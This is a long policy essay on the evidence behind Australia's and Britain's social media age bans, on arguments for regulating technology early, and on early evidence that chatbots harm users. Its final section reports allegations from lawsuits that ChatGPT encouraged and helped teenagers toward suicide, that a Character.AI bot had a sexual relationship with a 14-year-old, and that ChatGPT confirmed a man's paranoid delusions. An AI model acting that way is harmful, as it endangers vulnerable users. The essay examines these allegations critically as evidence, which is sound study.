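Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 436 adolescents just before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85 percent of the under-16s had used a restricted platform in the previous week, mostly through their own accounts. Only two-thirds of those users had encountered an age check, most commonly a request to state their age.

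To isolate the law's effect, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cut-off with those just above it. A teenager aged 15 years and 11 months is much like one aged 16 years and 1 month, except that the law applies only to the first. If daily use jumps at the sixteenth birthday, the law is the likely cause.

Barnes and colleagues found no clear jump in daily use at the law's age cut-off, but their study had little chance of finding one. The main analysis compared 49 teenagers below the cut-off with 38 above it and estimated a difference of 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −92 to +83 points. That range includes almost any effect the law could have had. They had planned the sample to detect a difference of 45 points, which would have meant the law halved daily use. Newspapers could fairly report that most children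 were still on the platforms, but the study cannot show that the law had no effect on how often they used them.

The simpler figures are even weak evidence of an effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over, which widened the gap between the groups by 18 points. The older group had only 100 members, and use was almost flat among 12- and 13-year-olds, so these figures are only a reason to test again with a larger sample.

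The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the law, is running a larger evaluation. It surveyed 4,121 children and a parent of each before the law took effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both that survey and a second one three months after the law began:

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
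| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parent is unaware of the child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use hardly fell, partly because children can watch without logging in or borrow someone else's account. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. Fewer thought that "most kids" use social media, which may matter more in the long run because parents and children often give in when everyone else seems to be online. More parents didn't know about their child's use, so some of it may have become harder to supervise.

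Some American commentators call this the Stanford report. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation, advised on the analysis and reviewed the text, but eSafety's staff analysed the data. The regulator is therefore assessing a law it also enforces, although it is frank about the poor results so far. Barnes and colleagues also cite an earlier eSafety survey of parents, in which as many as seven in ten children had kept their accounts.

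### A law that is not enforced and a law that does not help

The case for the ban assumes that platforms will check ages, that children will then use social media less, and that their health will improve as a result. The Australian figures show a failure at the first step. In a commentary on the BMJ study, quoted by Psychiatric News, the public health researcher Amrit Kaur Purba likewise distinguished between passing a restriction and enforcing it.

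A short calculation shows how little the early results on wellbeing can reveal. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points. Suppose each child who stopped gained 0.22 SD in wellbeing, the average effect in the trials that Burnell and colleagues pooled. Across all children, the average gain would be:

0.044 × 0.22 SD ≈ 0.01 SD

By the sample size formula in the previous section, a study would need more than 150,000 children in each of two groups to detect so small a gain reliably. Children who kept using the platforms may also have cut down, which would make the effect somewhat larger. Even so, a survey of 803 children would probably find no improvement whether or not giving up social media is good for them. eSafety similarly says that nobody can yet judge whether the law will achieve its aims, because the conditions for change do not exist yet.

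As with Indonesia's restrictions, a fair test of the benefits has to wait until children's use has fallen substantially. Better enforcement may be possible. Barnes and colleagues note that visits to pornographic websites in the UK fell by 30 to 50 percent after age checks began. But many teenagers want to be where their friends are, and if they evade every check a government is willing to impose, poor enforcement is a fault of the policy. A parent deciding whether to keep a child off Instagram needs to know whether abstinence helps, but a legislator needs to know whether the law does more good than harm given how platforms and teenagers will actually respond to it.

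Supporters of the ban can also say it is too early to tell. A commentary in Outlook India (2026) compares the law to Britain's ban on ever selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, which is meant to change the habits of a generation. On this view, children under eight who haven't started using social media matter most, and the full effects may take a decade to appear. This is reasonable, since established habits are hard to break, but supporters should say now what they expect the surveys to show after two years.

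### Britain decides before its study is published

The British government announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-16s from certain platforms by the following spring. It had also commissioned the market research company Savanta to study about 300 families who tried restrictions at home from 2 to 31 May. LBC's *Teens without social media are less stressed and better rested* describes three versions: removing the apps, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and a limit of 15 minutes a day for each app. Researchers interviewed the families before the restrictions began and again in June. The report came out in July, after the government had made its decision.

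Families reported better sleep, more focus at school and more time together. Many young people also felt cut off from their friends, particularly without Snapchat's group chats, though they began to text, call and meet instead. The 15-minute limit worked worst, and some participants switched to other devices or platforms.

The findings are weak evidence for Technology Secretary Liz Kendall's conclusion that "the benefits are real". LBC mentions no comparison group that carried on as usual, so the study cannot separate the effect of the restrictions from other changes in May, including a week's school holiday. Participants also knew what the restrictions were for and could earn a £20 bonus for complying. Interviews like these are more useful for working out how to run a ban than for deciding whether to have one. They show, for instance, which limits families find impossible to keep and which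 apps children miss most.

Participants in the study also quit largely alone, whereas a national ban is supposed to affect everyone at once, so the results may overstate the isolation a ban would cause. The results may also overstate the benefits if participants said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

### Whether anyone will be able to measure the effect

Australia planned to measure the effects of its law, but it did not design the rollout to make them easy to measure. Its preparation was good by the standards of most legislation. eSafety collected data before the law began and will return to the same children at six, twelve and twenty-four months, supplementing what they report with phone-tracking and administrative data. An independent review must begin within two years of the start date. Barnes and colleagues plan their own follow-up at twelve months, and *Tracking mental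 health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to study the law's effects on mental health in four rounds of surveys.

All these studies lack a natural comparison group because the law took effect on the same day for every child under 16 in Australia. There is no equivalent of the colleges that were still waiting for Facebook, so a change in children's mental health could be due to the law or to anything else that happened in the same months. Even the pre-law survey was taken after a national publicity campaign began in October 2025, so some families may already have changed their habits.

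Researchers can still compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, but this would not show any benefit of never starting social media. A 15-year-old close to the cut-off has probably used it for years, has friends who are already 16, and will be allowed back within months. Researchers can also compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Comparisons with other countries are possible too, though they become harder as more countries adopt their own bans.

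Australia's social media minimum age law may even make some of the research harder. O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026) point out in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment* that researchers often recruit teenagers through social media, and they expect studies of 13- to 15-year-olds to become slower and less representative.

A staged rollout would have given researchers a fairer test. Australia, for example, could have started the law in some states a year before others, although platforms would have had to check where users lived. Another option would be a birth-date rule like the one for tobacco. Children born just after the chosen date would stay off social media for years longer than those born just before it, rather than a few months longer as under a minimum age, so any difference would have more time to appear. Both designs would delay protection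 for some children, and friends under different rules would still affect one another. Britain could still phase in its ban, which has not yet started.

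## What the unsettled dispute implies about regulating earlier

Australia and Britain acted on disputed evidence, but many supporters of AI regulation think governments should have acted much sooner. In *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World*, the Center for AI Policy complains that Americans are "still holding studies" on social media and screen time while they lose the chance to avoid the same mistakes with AI. The complaint assumes that if the evidence is still disputed after so many years, legislators waited too long.

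A dispute over social media harms can last because the effect is tiny, because it is hard to measure, or because nobody collected the right data, and each explanation suggests a different policy. The lack of a settled answer therefore doesn't by itself show that AI should be regulated before harm is observed. A long dispute also counts slightly against the most alarming claims about social media, since a harm that ruined most users' lives would probably have shown up even in flawed studies.

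### Three explanations for the same dispute

If the effects are small and legislators were right to hold back, larger studies should give results close to zero, and better measurement should shrink the apparent harm. Some findings fit this prediction. The Manchester study of 25,000 pupils found that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression, and leaving Facebook before the 2020 election barely changed how much people disliked the other party. *The Science is Not Settled* (2026), by EFF, a digital rights group that opposes bans for teenagers, calls the evidence "mixed, blurry, and often contradictory", though mixed evidence is not the same as evidence of a small effect.

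This explanation fits poorly with the damage Facebook's arrival did to students' mental health, or with the shift in opinions when X switched on its algorithm. A small average effect also doesn't show that restraint was right. That judgment requires comparing the extra cases of depression the effect could still cause among millions of teenagers with the burden of preventing them. If the explanation is correct, legislators can take their time over chatbots' gradual effects on ordinary users, but the explanation doesn't apply to an AI-assisted attack.

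Alternatively, the usual methods may be missing real effects. If so, studies of whole groups should find more harm than studies of individuals, and starting to use a platform should have a larger effect than stopping. The X experiment fits the second prediction, but the college study of Facebook did not find the larger effect that the first implies. For AI, hidden effects would mean there is no point in waiting for trials of individual users where the harm spreads through schools or workplaces. But methods that miss the harm would also miss the benefit of a rule against it, so a legislature that acted early for this reason could keep a useless law for decades without finding out.

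The remaining possibility is that someone could have gathered the evidence, but the companies that held the data had no reason to. If so, questions should be easier to answer when companies cooperate, and company files should contain relevant findings that outsiders never saw. Both have happened. Meta's collaboration with academics ruled out some strong claims about polarization, and its abandoned 2020 trial and its figures on eating disorder content show that it could investigate the wellbeing of its users, including teenagers, when it chose to.

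Company secrecy only partly explains the missing evidence, because outside researchers and their funders also left evidence uncollected. The college study by Braghieri and colleagues needed no experiment by the company, yet it appeared some 16 years after the events it analysed.

This explanation has the most direct consequences for AI. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) recommends transparency, access for researchers and investment in research. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. A law could start to fill those gaps before anyone knows how harmful chatbots are.

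All three explanations may be partly right. A few weeks on Facebook may hardly affect the average adult's politics, and years of use may have effects that nobody can isolate. Meta also keeps the data on what vulnerable teenagers see.

### ITIF's objection

ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025) disputes the assumption that early rules would have produced a better online world. People disagree about what "better" means, since some want platforms to remove more controversial posts and others want them to remove fewer. They also disagree about what laws should require. Congress has tried for years to pass a national privacy law but remains deadlocked over whether individuals may sue, whether federal law should override state law, and whether users must opt in or opt out. Laws that do pass can cause harm, as when rules against online sex trafficking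 put sex workers in danger. ITIF asks how legislators who cannot agree now could have agreed 20 years ago, when they knew less.

The think tank ITIF has since applied this objection to chatbots. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) accuses legislators of "recycling this playbook" of age checks and bans from social media policy. ITIF counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety so far. It prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

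Some proposals rely on a disputed account of social media. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues for treating AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, as a public health problem. Drugs and medical devices must be proven safe before sale, but information technology does not have to be. Brookings says the evidence of harm from screen time and social media means this difference "can no longer be justified". Anyone who doubts that evidence can reject this part of the argument. But Brookings also makes claims about the chatbots themselves, such as that they are addictive by design, which could be true even if social media were harmless.

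ITIF's position has two weaknesses. First, it says nobody can predict what a world with AI will look like in 20 years, yet it calls the potential cost of regulating too early "massive". If the future is that uncertain, so is the cost. Second, a policy of addressing only documented harms works badly when the companies decide what anyone can document.

People can also oppose a particular early rule without opposing all early rules. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues that banning children from chatbots would be even worse than banning them from social media, because it would not address the real problems. Geist (2026) still says that chatbots need regulation.

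### The argument from past panics

In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this case to describe a cycle with four stages:

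1. A new technology spreads, and people blame it for social changes that worry them.
2. Politicians gain attention by opposing it, and ask scientists for a solution.
3. Scientists start again from basic questions, because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology.
4. Their results come too late to guide policy, and public concern moves to something newer.

Comic books went through the same cycle. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for maladjusted children, and his work helped bring about restrictive laws. Youth violence remained a problem, and people later blamed it on television, video games and music.

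ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) introduces a discussion of the history of technology panics by saying that "generations of fear mongers" have blamed new technologies for society's ills. This history is a strong argument for restraint, because if people become alarmed about every technology that children enjoy, their alarm is weak evidence that the latest one is dangerous. Legislators' quick move from social media to chatbots would then show only that the cycle of alarm has restarted.

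But the history doesn't show that the earlier fears were wrong. Orben says that evidence settled none of these panics and that people became worried about something else. A list of old fears that now seem funny also leaves out early warnings that proved correct, such as those about lead in gasoline. And the case against social media now includes randomized trials and natural experiments, which Preston did not have.

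Orben calls the precautionary principle, which makes companies prove that a product is harmless, "very extreme". But she accepts an argument David Collingridge made in 1980 about controlling technology. When a technology is new, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. She therefore discusses a "science court" that would recommend policies before the evidence was complete, while other researchers monitored the results and corrected mistakes.

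### What a rule from 2010 would have covered

Legislators regulating social media around 2010 would have written rules for the dangers they could see. In 2006 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to make schools and libraries block social networking sites, largely because of sexual predators, but it never became law. Privacy was another concern. A 1998 law already required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, so most platforms set their minimum age at 13. ITIF's *The Flawed Narrative Driving Tech Bans for Kids* (2026) says such requirements have effectively kept younger children off social media, though for years a child could get past them by entering a false date of birth.

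Few people expected the platforms to damage democracy. The New Atlantis' *The New Net Delusion* describes how the 2009 protests in Iran and then the Arab Spring spread the belief that social media was helping people rise up against authoritarian governments. A law on political content written in those years might have tried to protect the platforms' influence.

Strong rules against predators could have reduced a harm that nobody disputes and that still affects many teenagers. They would have done little about the other alleged harms. A minimum age of 16 would not have protected the college students in the Facebook study, and neither would a rule on algorithmic feeds, because their version of Facebook had none.

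Even if regulators had guessed early which feature to restrict, the rule might not have helped much. The advocacy group Concerned Women for America writes in *History Doesn’t Repeat, But It Often Rhymes* that early MySpace and Facebook showed posts essentially in chronological order. A law requiring that order would have cost the companies little before they built their businesses around ranking. But the 2020 trials of chronological feeds give little reason to think it would have reduced political polarization.

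Early laws can also lock in permissive rules. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when the typical online service resembled a bulletin board, and the law still constrains courts, as it did in the New Mexico case.

### How often precaution proves unnecessary

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner (2013) tried to count mistaken precautions. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk did not exist.

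Only four of the 88 cases qualified. One was the American campaign against swine flu in 1976, which vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A rare nerve disease was more common among vaccinated people. The others were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in anticipation of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain, which sceptics had dismissed but which damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States. Another third were undecided. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, or cases where critics had considered only part of the risk or where reducing one risk would have increased another.

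Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their count of four false alarms in 88 cases is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the 88 were not a random sample of precautionary rules. Most came from a few works on scares and overregulation, so the count does not show that precaution is mistaken less than 5 percent of the time. Comparing the four false alarms only with the roughly 29 real risks would raise the share to about 12 percent, but that figure has the same sampling problem.

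In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier publication of the count, Cox (2007) objects that some of the "real" risks were unproven. He says the researchers treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as established causes. If he is right, some of the risks counted as real may have been false alarms.

The count is even harder to apply to social media. Hansen and Tickner examined only health and environmental cases, and under their definition a rule cannot count as a false alarm while the science remains unsettled. Even if Australia's minimum age did no good, it would count as undecided until researchers became confident that social media was harmless. The definition also depends on whether the risk was real, so a badly designed rule against a real risk would never count as a false alarm.

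### What a privacy law may have cost

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data. It is one of the few major digital laws whose costs economists have tried to measure. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47 percent.

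The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so few people would have missed them. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, and the number that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40 percent. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent, not counting any value people place on privacy. Privacy improved modestly, with apps that asked for sensitive permissions falling from 75 percent of usage before the law to 71 percent after it.

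Computer scientists at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused much of the disappearance. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and its store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data disappeared faster, but Google was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules, so that pattern fits both explanations.

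The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But the law affected apps worldwide, which left no unaffected region for comparison, so the true cost could be well below the estimate. The Oxford researchers say nobody can separate the effects of the law from those of Google's removals without more data from Google. The cost of regulating a technology company can therefore be as hard to establish as the harm the company does, and for similar reasons.

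### The version of the argument that survives

The dispute over social media does not by itself show that governments should have restricted the platforms sooner. Anyone arguing that they should have must also show that a law written at the time would have reduced the harm, with acceptable drawbacks.

The unsettled dispute much better supports the claim that governments should have made companies help produce evidence sooner, by giving researchers data and introducing major features in some places before others. If the effects were small, such rules might have spared teenagers many bans. If the effects were real but hard to detect, staged launches would have let researchers compare whole communities, which trials of individuals cannot do. And if companies were withholding the answers, the rules would have given them to researchers years ago.

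Some sceptics of regulation could accept this. *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed and Not for the Better*, from the free-market think tank AEI, recommends starting with the least intervention that achieves a specific goal and adjusting it in response to outcomes. Like Orben's monitored decisions, that approach works only if someone outside the companies can measure the outcomes.

Duties to share data also have drawbacks. In the German survey, 85 percent of developers named administrative burdens as a challenge of complying with the GDPR, so it would make sense to start with the largest companies. Researchers' access to teenagers' private messages or chatbot conversations would also need strict limits.

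For AI, premises 1 and 2 therefore justify early rules that produce evidence about gradual harms. Early restrictions also need either evidence about AI itself or a reason to think legislators will not get a second chance.

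## Early evidence on harm from chatbots

The dispute over chatbots is much like the one over social media. Parents say that a product harmed their children or contributed to their deaths, and a company replies that the child was already in trouble. In both disputes, individual cases drew public attention before any large study did. But the chatbot evidence concerns AI itself, so it could support restrictions on AI that the social media evidence cannot.

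### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that one chatbot had a romantic and sexual relationship with him and that the service had no way of alerting an adult, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. The defendants settled her case and four others in January 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms, and the settlement did not determine what had caused Setzer's death.

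Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots a few months earlier. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and said it would sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). The company had also struggled to earn enough revenue (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026), so its failure is not evidence that the allegations were true.

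The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him practical help. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, whose terms forbid asking for advice on suicide. It also says Raine told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he had asked for help ignored him (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The conversation logs OpenAI relies on are sealed, so outsiders cannot check its account.

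Earlier suicidal thoughts would not by themselves clear the company. As in K.G.M.'s case, the product need not be the only cause, and a bad reply may most affect a boy who is already at risk. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could fail in long conversations, according to News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025). That admission supports the claim that the product had a defect, but not that the defect caused this death.

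A newer case may lack the kind of history that OpenAI describes in Raine's. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents say that he had no history of mental illness and used ChatGPT only occasionally until January, when he began asking it about philosophy. They also say that police identified these discussions as a contributing factor (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). If they are right, earlier mental illness does not explain his death. But these are a family's allegations, and he may have hidden his distress from his parents.

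In early 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together the California cases, including Raine's. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports thirteen. Coordination lets one court manage the shared evidence, but it does not determine whether the claims are true.

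States have since sued OpenAI too, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight others on 14 October. Their main claim is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, so they may not have to prove how much harm the product did, as in New Mexico's case against Meta. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)), so they are not eight independent investigations. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has protections designed for younger users (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)).

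Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November for at least $2 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026), the state based that sum on how many children in Oregon use or could use ChatGPT. The sum therefore reflects children's exposure to ChatGPT rather than injuries to them.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about at least six deaths to which chatbots had allegedly contributed (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Six deaths among hundreds of millions of users are weak evidence of how often chatbots contribute to a death. The true number could be far higher, because most families never read the conversations. It is also possible that chatbots were not decisive even in these six deaths.

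### Delusions and the use of health records

Some of the lawsuits allege a harm that hardly figured in the dispute over social media. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. His estate says that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions that people he knew were plotting against him. According to the complaint, he had also struggled with alcohol. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's suit to proceed alongside a separate one by his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused either death.

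According to Duffy, mental health experts began warning in 2025 that chatbots could contribute to delusions in adults. A psychiatrist's case report can include facts that a complaint often lacks, such as a diagnosis, the patient's medication, and whether the delusions began before the conversations did. Long conversations can be a symptom of mania, since someone who becomes manic may sleep little and type to a chatbot all night. The evidence that the chatbot contributed would be stronger if the delusions started only after weeks of heavy use and faded when that use stopped. Even a careful case report cannot show how many users are affected.

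Researchers could count cases in health records by searching psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots and reading the matches. But they would miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots, and the count would rise as more doctors learned to ask, even if no more patients were becoming ill. Researchers would learn more by comparing first admissions for psychosis or mania between places that took up chatbots at different times, as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges that got Facebook at different times.

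### OpenAI's count of users in distress

OpenAI has a record that no hospital has, namely the conversations themselves. In October 2025 it estimated how many of them showed signs of serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the shares of users in a given week were:

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users |
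|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The numbers of people come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and do not add up to a total.

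OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count because even a very good detector raises many false alarms. If 1,000 in every million users express suicidal plans, a detector that catches 90 percent of them finds 900. If it also wrongly flags 0.06 percent of the other 999,000, it adds about 600 more. The company would then report 1,500 users per million, or 0.15 percent, and two in five of them would be false alarms. The estimate could instead be too low if the detector misses many people who express their intentions indirectly.

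The company published these figures mainly to show that its product had improved. Clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from its new model than from GPT-4o, an older model that many of the lawsuits blame, but they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about what a desirable reply was. A later outside test by Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews products for children, was less favourable. It gave ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. The chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other resource in a quarter of them, according to Oregon's complaint, which Freedom Bunker quotes. Neither test measured how the replies affected the people who read them.

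### How many would have been in crisis anyway

Newspapers could easily present 1.2 million people a week as a measure of the damage ChatGPT does. It would be one only if none of those people would have been suicidal without it. The number that matters is a difference:

harm caused = users in crisis − users who would have been in crisis without the chatbot

OpenAI has estimated the first number on the right. Nobody has measured the second, but an illustration shows that it could be large. Suppose that 1 percent of people make a suicide plan at some point in a year, and that each of them is actively planning in four weeks of that year. In any one week, the share of people who are planning is:

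1% × 4 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.077%

Among 800 million people, that share is about 615,000, or roughly half of OpenAI's figure. If the planning lasts eight weeks instead of four, the share doubles to 0.154 percent, enough to account for all of OpenAI's figure. On those assumptions, OpenAI would have found about 1.2 million people a week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

The illustration does not show that ChatGPT is harmless. Only some people in crisis would tell a chatbot about it, so the 1.2 million might come from a much larger group. ChatGPT's users may be younger or more troubled than average, which would raise the number expected even if the chatbot did no harm. A chatbot could also talk one person out of suicide and push another towards it, so an unchanged total could hide the kind of harm the lawsuits concern.

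Researchers would need a comparison group to separate these possibilities. For example, a company could give a new feature, such as memory of past conversations, to a random half of its users a year before the rest. With users' consent, researchers could compare deaths and hospital treatment for self-harm between the two groups. They should not compare how often users mention suicide, because people will mention it more often to a chatbot they trust more.

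The study would have to be enormous. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year, and that the feature raises this by a tenth. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need:

people in each half = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00010 + 0.00011) ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 16.5 million

Self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment is more common than suicide. For an outcome ten times as common as suicide, about 1.6 million people in each half of the experiment would be enough. No university could recruit that many, but a company with 800 million weekly users could. The experiment would measure the effect of the feature rather than of chatbots as a whole, but that would still be useful because a company or regulator can change a feature.

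Changes that companies make to their chatbots may offer a cheaper way to test for harm. Character.AI closed its conversations to under-18s, so researchers could compare users on either side of the age limit, as they did in Australia, but the bankruptcy will make that harder to arrange. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If heavy users of GPT-4o then recovered faster than similar users of other models, this would be some evidence that GPT-4o had harmed them, though losing a companion can itself cause distress.

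### Surveys and trials

Chatbots have spread quickly among young people. In a Pew Research Center survey published in December 2025, 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used them and about 30 percent used them daily (reported in McLaughlin 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). OpenAI says that 90 percent of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, skills or productivity. Even if that is accurate, a teenager who starts with these uses can move on to others. Raine began with schoolwork, and Habib's parents say their son at first asked about homework, cameras and hiking routes.

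Researchers have also studied how chatbot users feel, because surveys of use do not measure harm. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, summarises earlier findings that a companion can relieve loneliness in the moment because users feel heard. It adds that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little support from others. The same person can experience both effects, feeling better after each conversation but having fewer friends by the end of the year.

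*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports the second pattern, in which sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people. As with teenagers on Instagram, the cause could run the other way. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which people with few friends offline were more likely to use a chatbot for company, and those who did had lower wellbeing, but they may already have been lonely. The same review cites a study that found more distress in what AI companion users wrote, although the users described feeling supported. That study had a comparison group but did not randomly assign people to it.

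*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), an early randomized trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures.

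That result is observational, even though it comes from a randomized trial. The trial randomly assigned participants a version of the chatbot, such as text or voice, and a type of conversation to have with it, but participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. Lonely participants may simply have talked for longer. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one for a month makes people lonelier than not using one.

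A smaller trial did include such a group. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the claim that companions are addictive by design, at least for people assigned to use them.

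With about 91 people in each group, however, the trial had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.41 standard deviations (SD) or larger, roughly twice the effect on depression in Burnell's pooled trials of giving up social media. The trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 SD. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted company were more inclined to treat the chatbot as human, and those who treated it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A small average effect could therefore hide a larger one on the users who concern clinicians most. But that attitude was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the larger effects.

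### Where the pattern repeats

The table sets some early steps in the two disputes side by side.

| Step | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Product opens to the general public | Facebook, 2006 | ChatGPT, late 2022 |
| Trial lasting about four weeks | Leaving Facebook, 2018 | MIT and OpenAI, published 2025 |
| Example of a law to protect young users | Australia's minimum age, 2024 | California's companion chatbot law, 2025 |
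| Jury decides whether a product harmed a user | Los Angeles, March 2026 | No verdict in the cases above |

After about three years, the evidence on chatbots is in roughly the state that the evidence on social media reached after twelve or more. It has the same weaknesses: the trials last weeks, the heaviest users have chosen to be heavy users, and the companies hold the best data. The chatbot trials are better in one respect, because Guingrich and Graziano could assign people to start chatting every day, whereas most social media trials can only ask long-time users to stop.

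Conversation logs are the largest improvement in the evidence. They can show whether a user mentioned suicide before the chatbot did, and how the chatbot replied. OpenAI and Raine's parents can still draw opposite conclusions from the same conversations because logs don't show what the user would have done otherwise.

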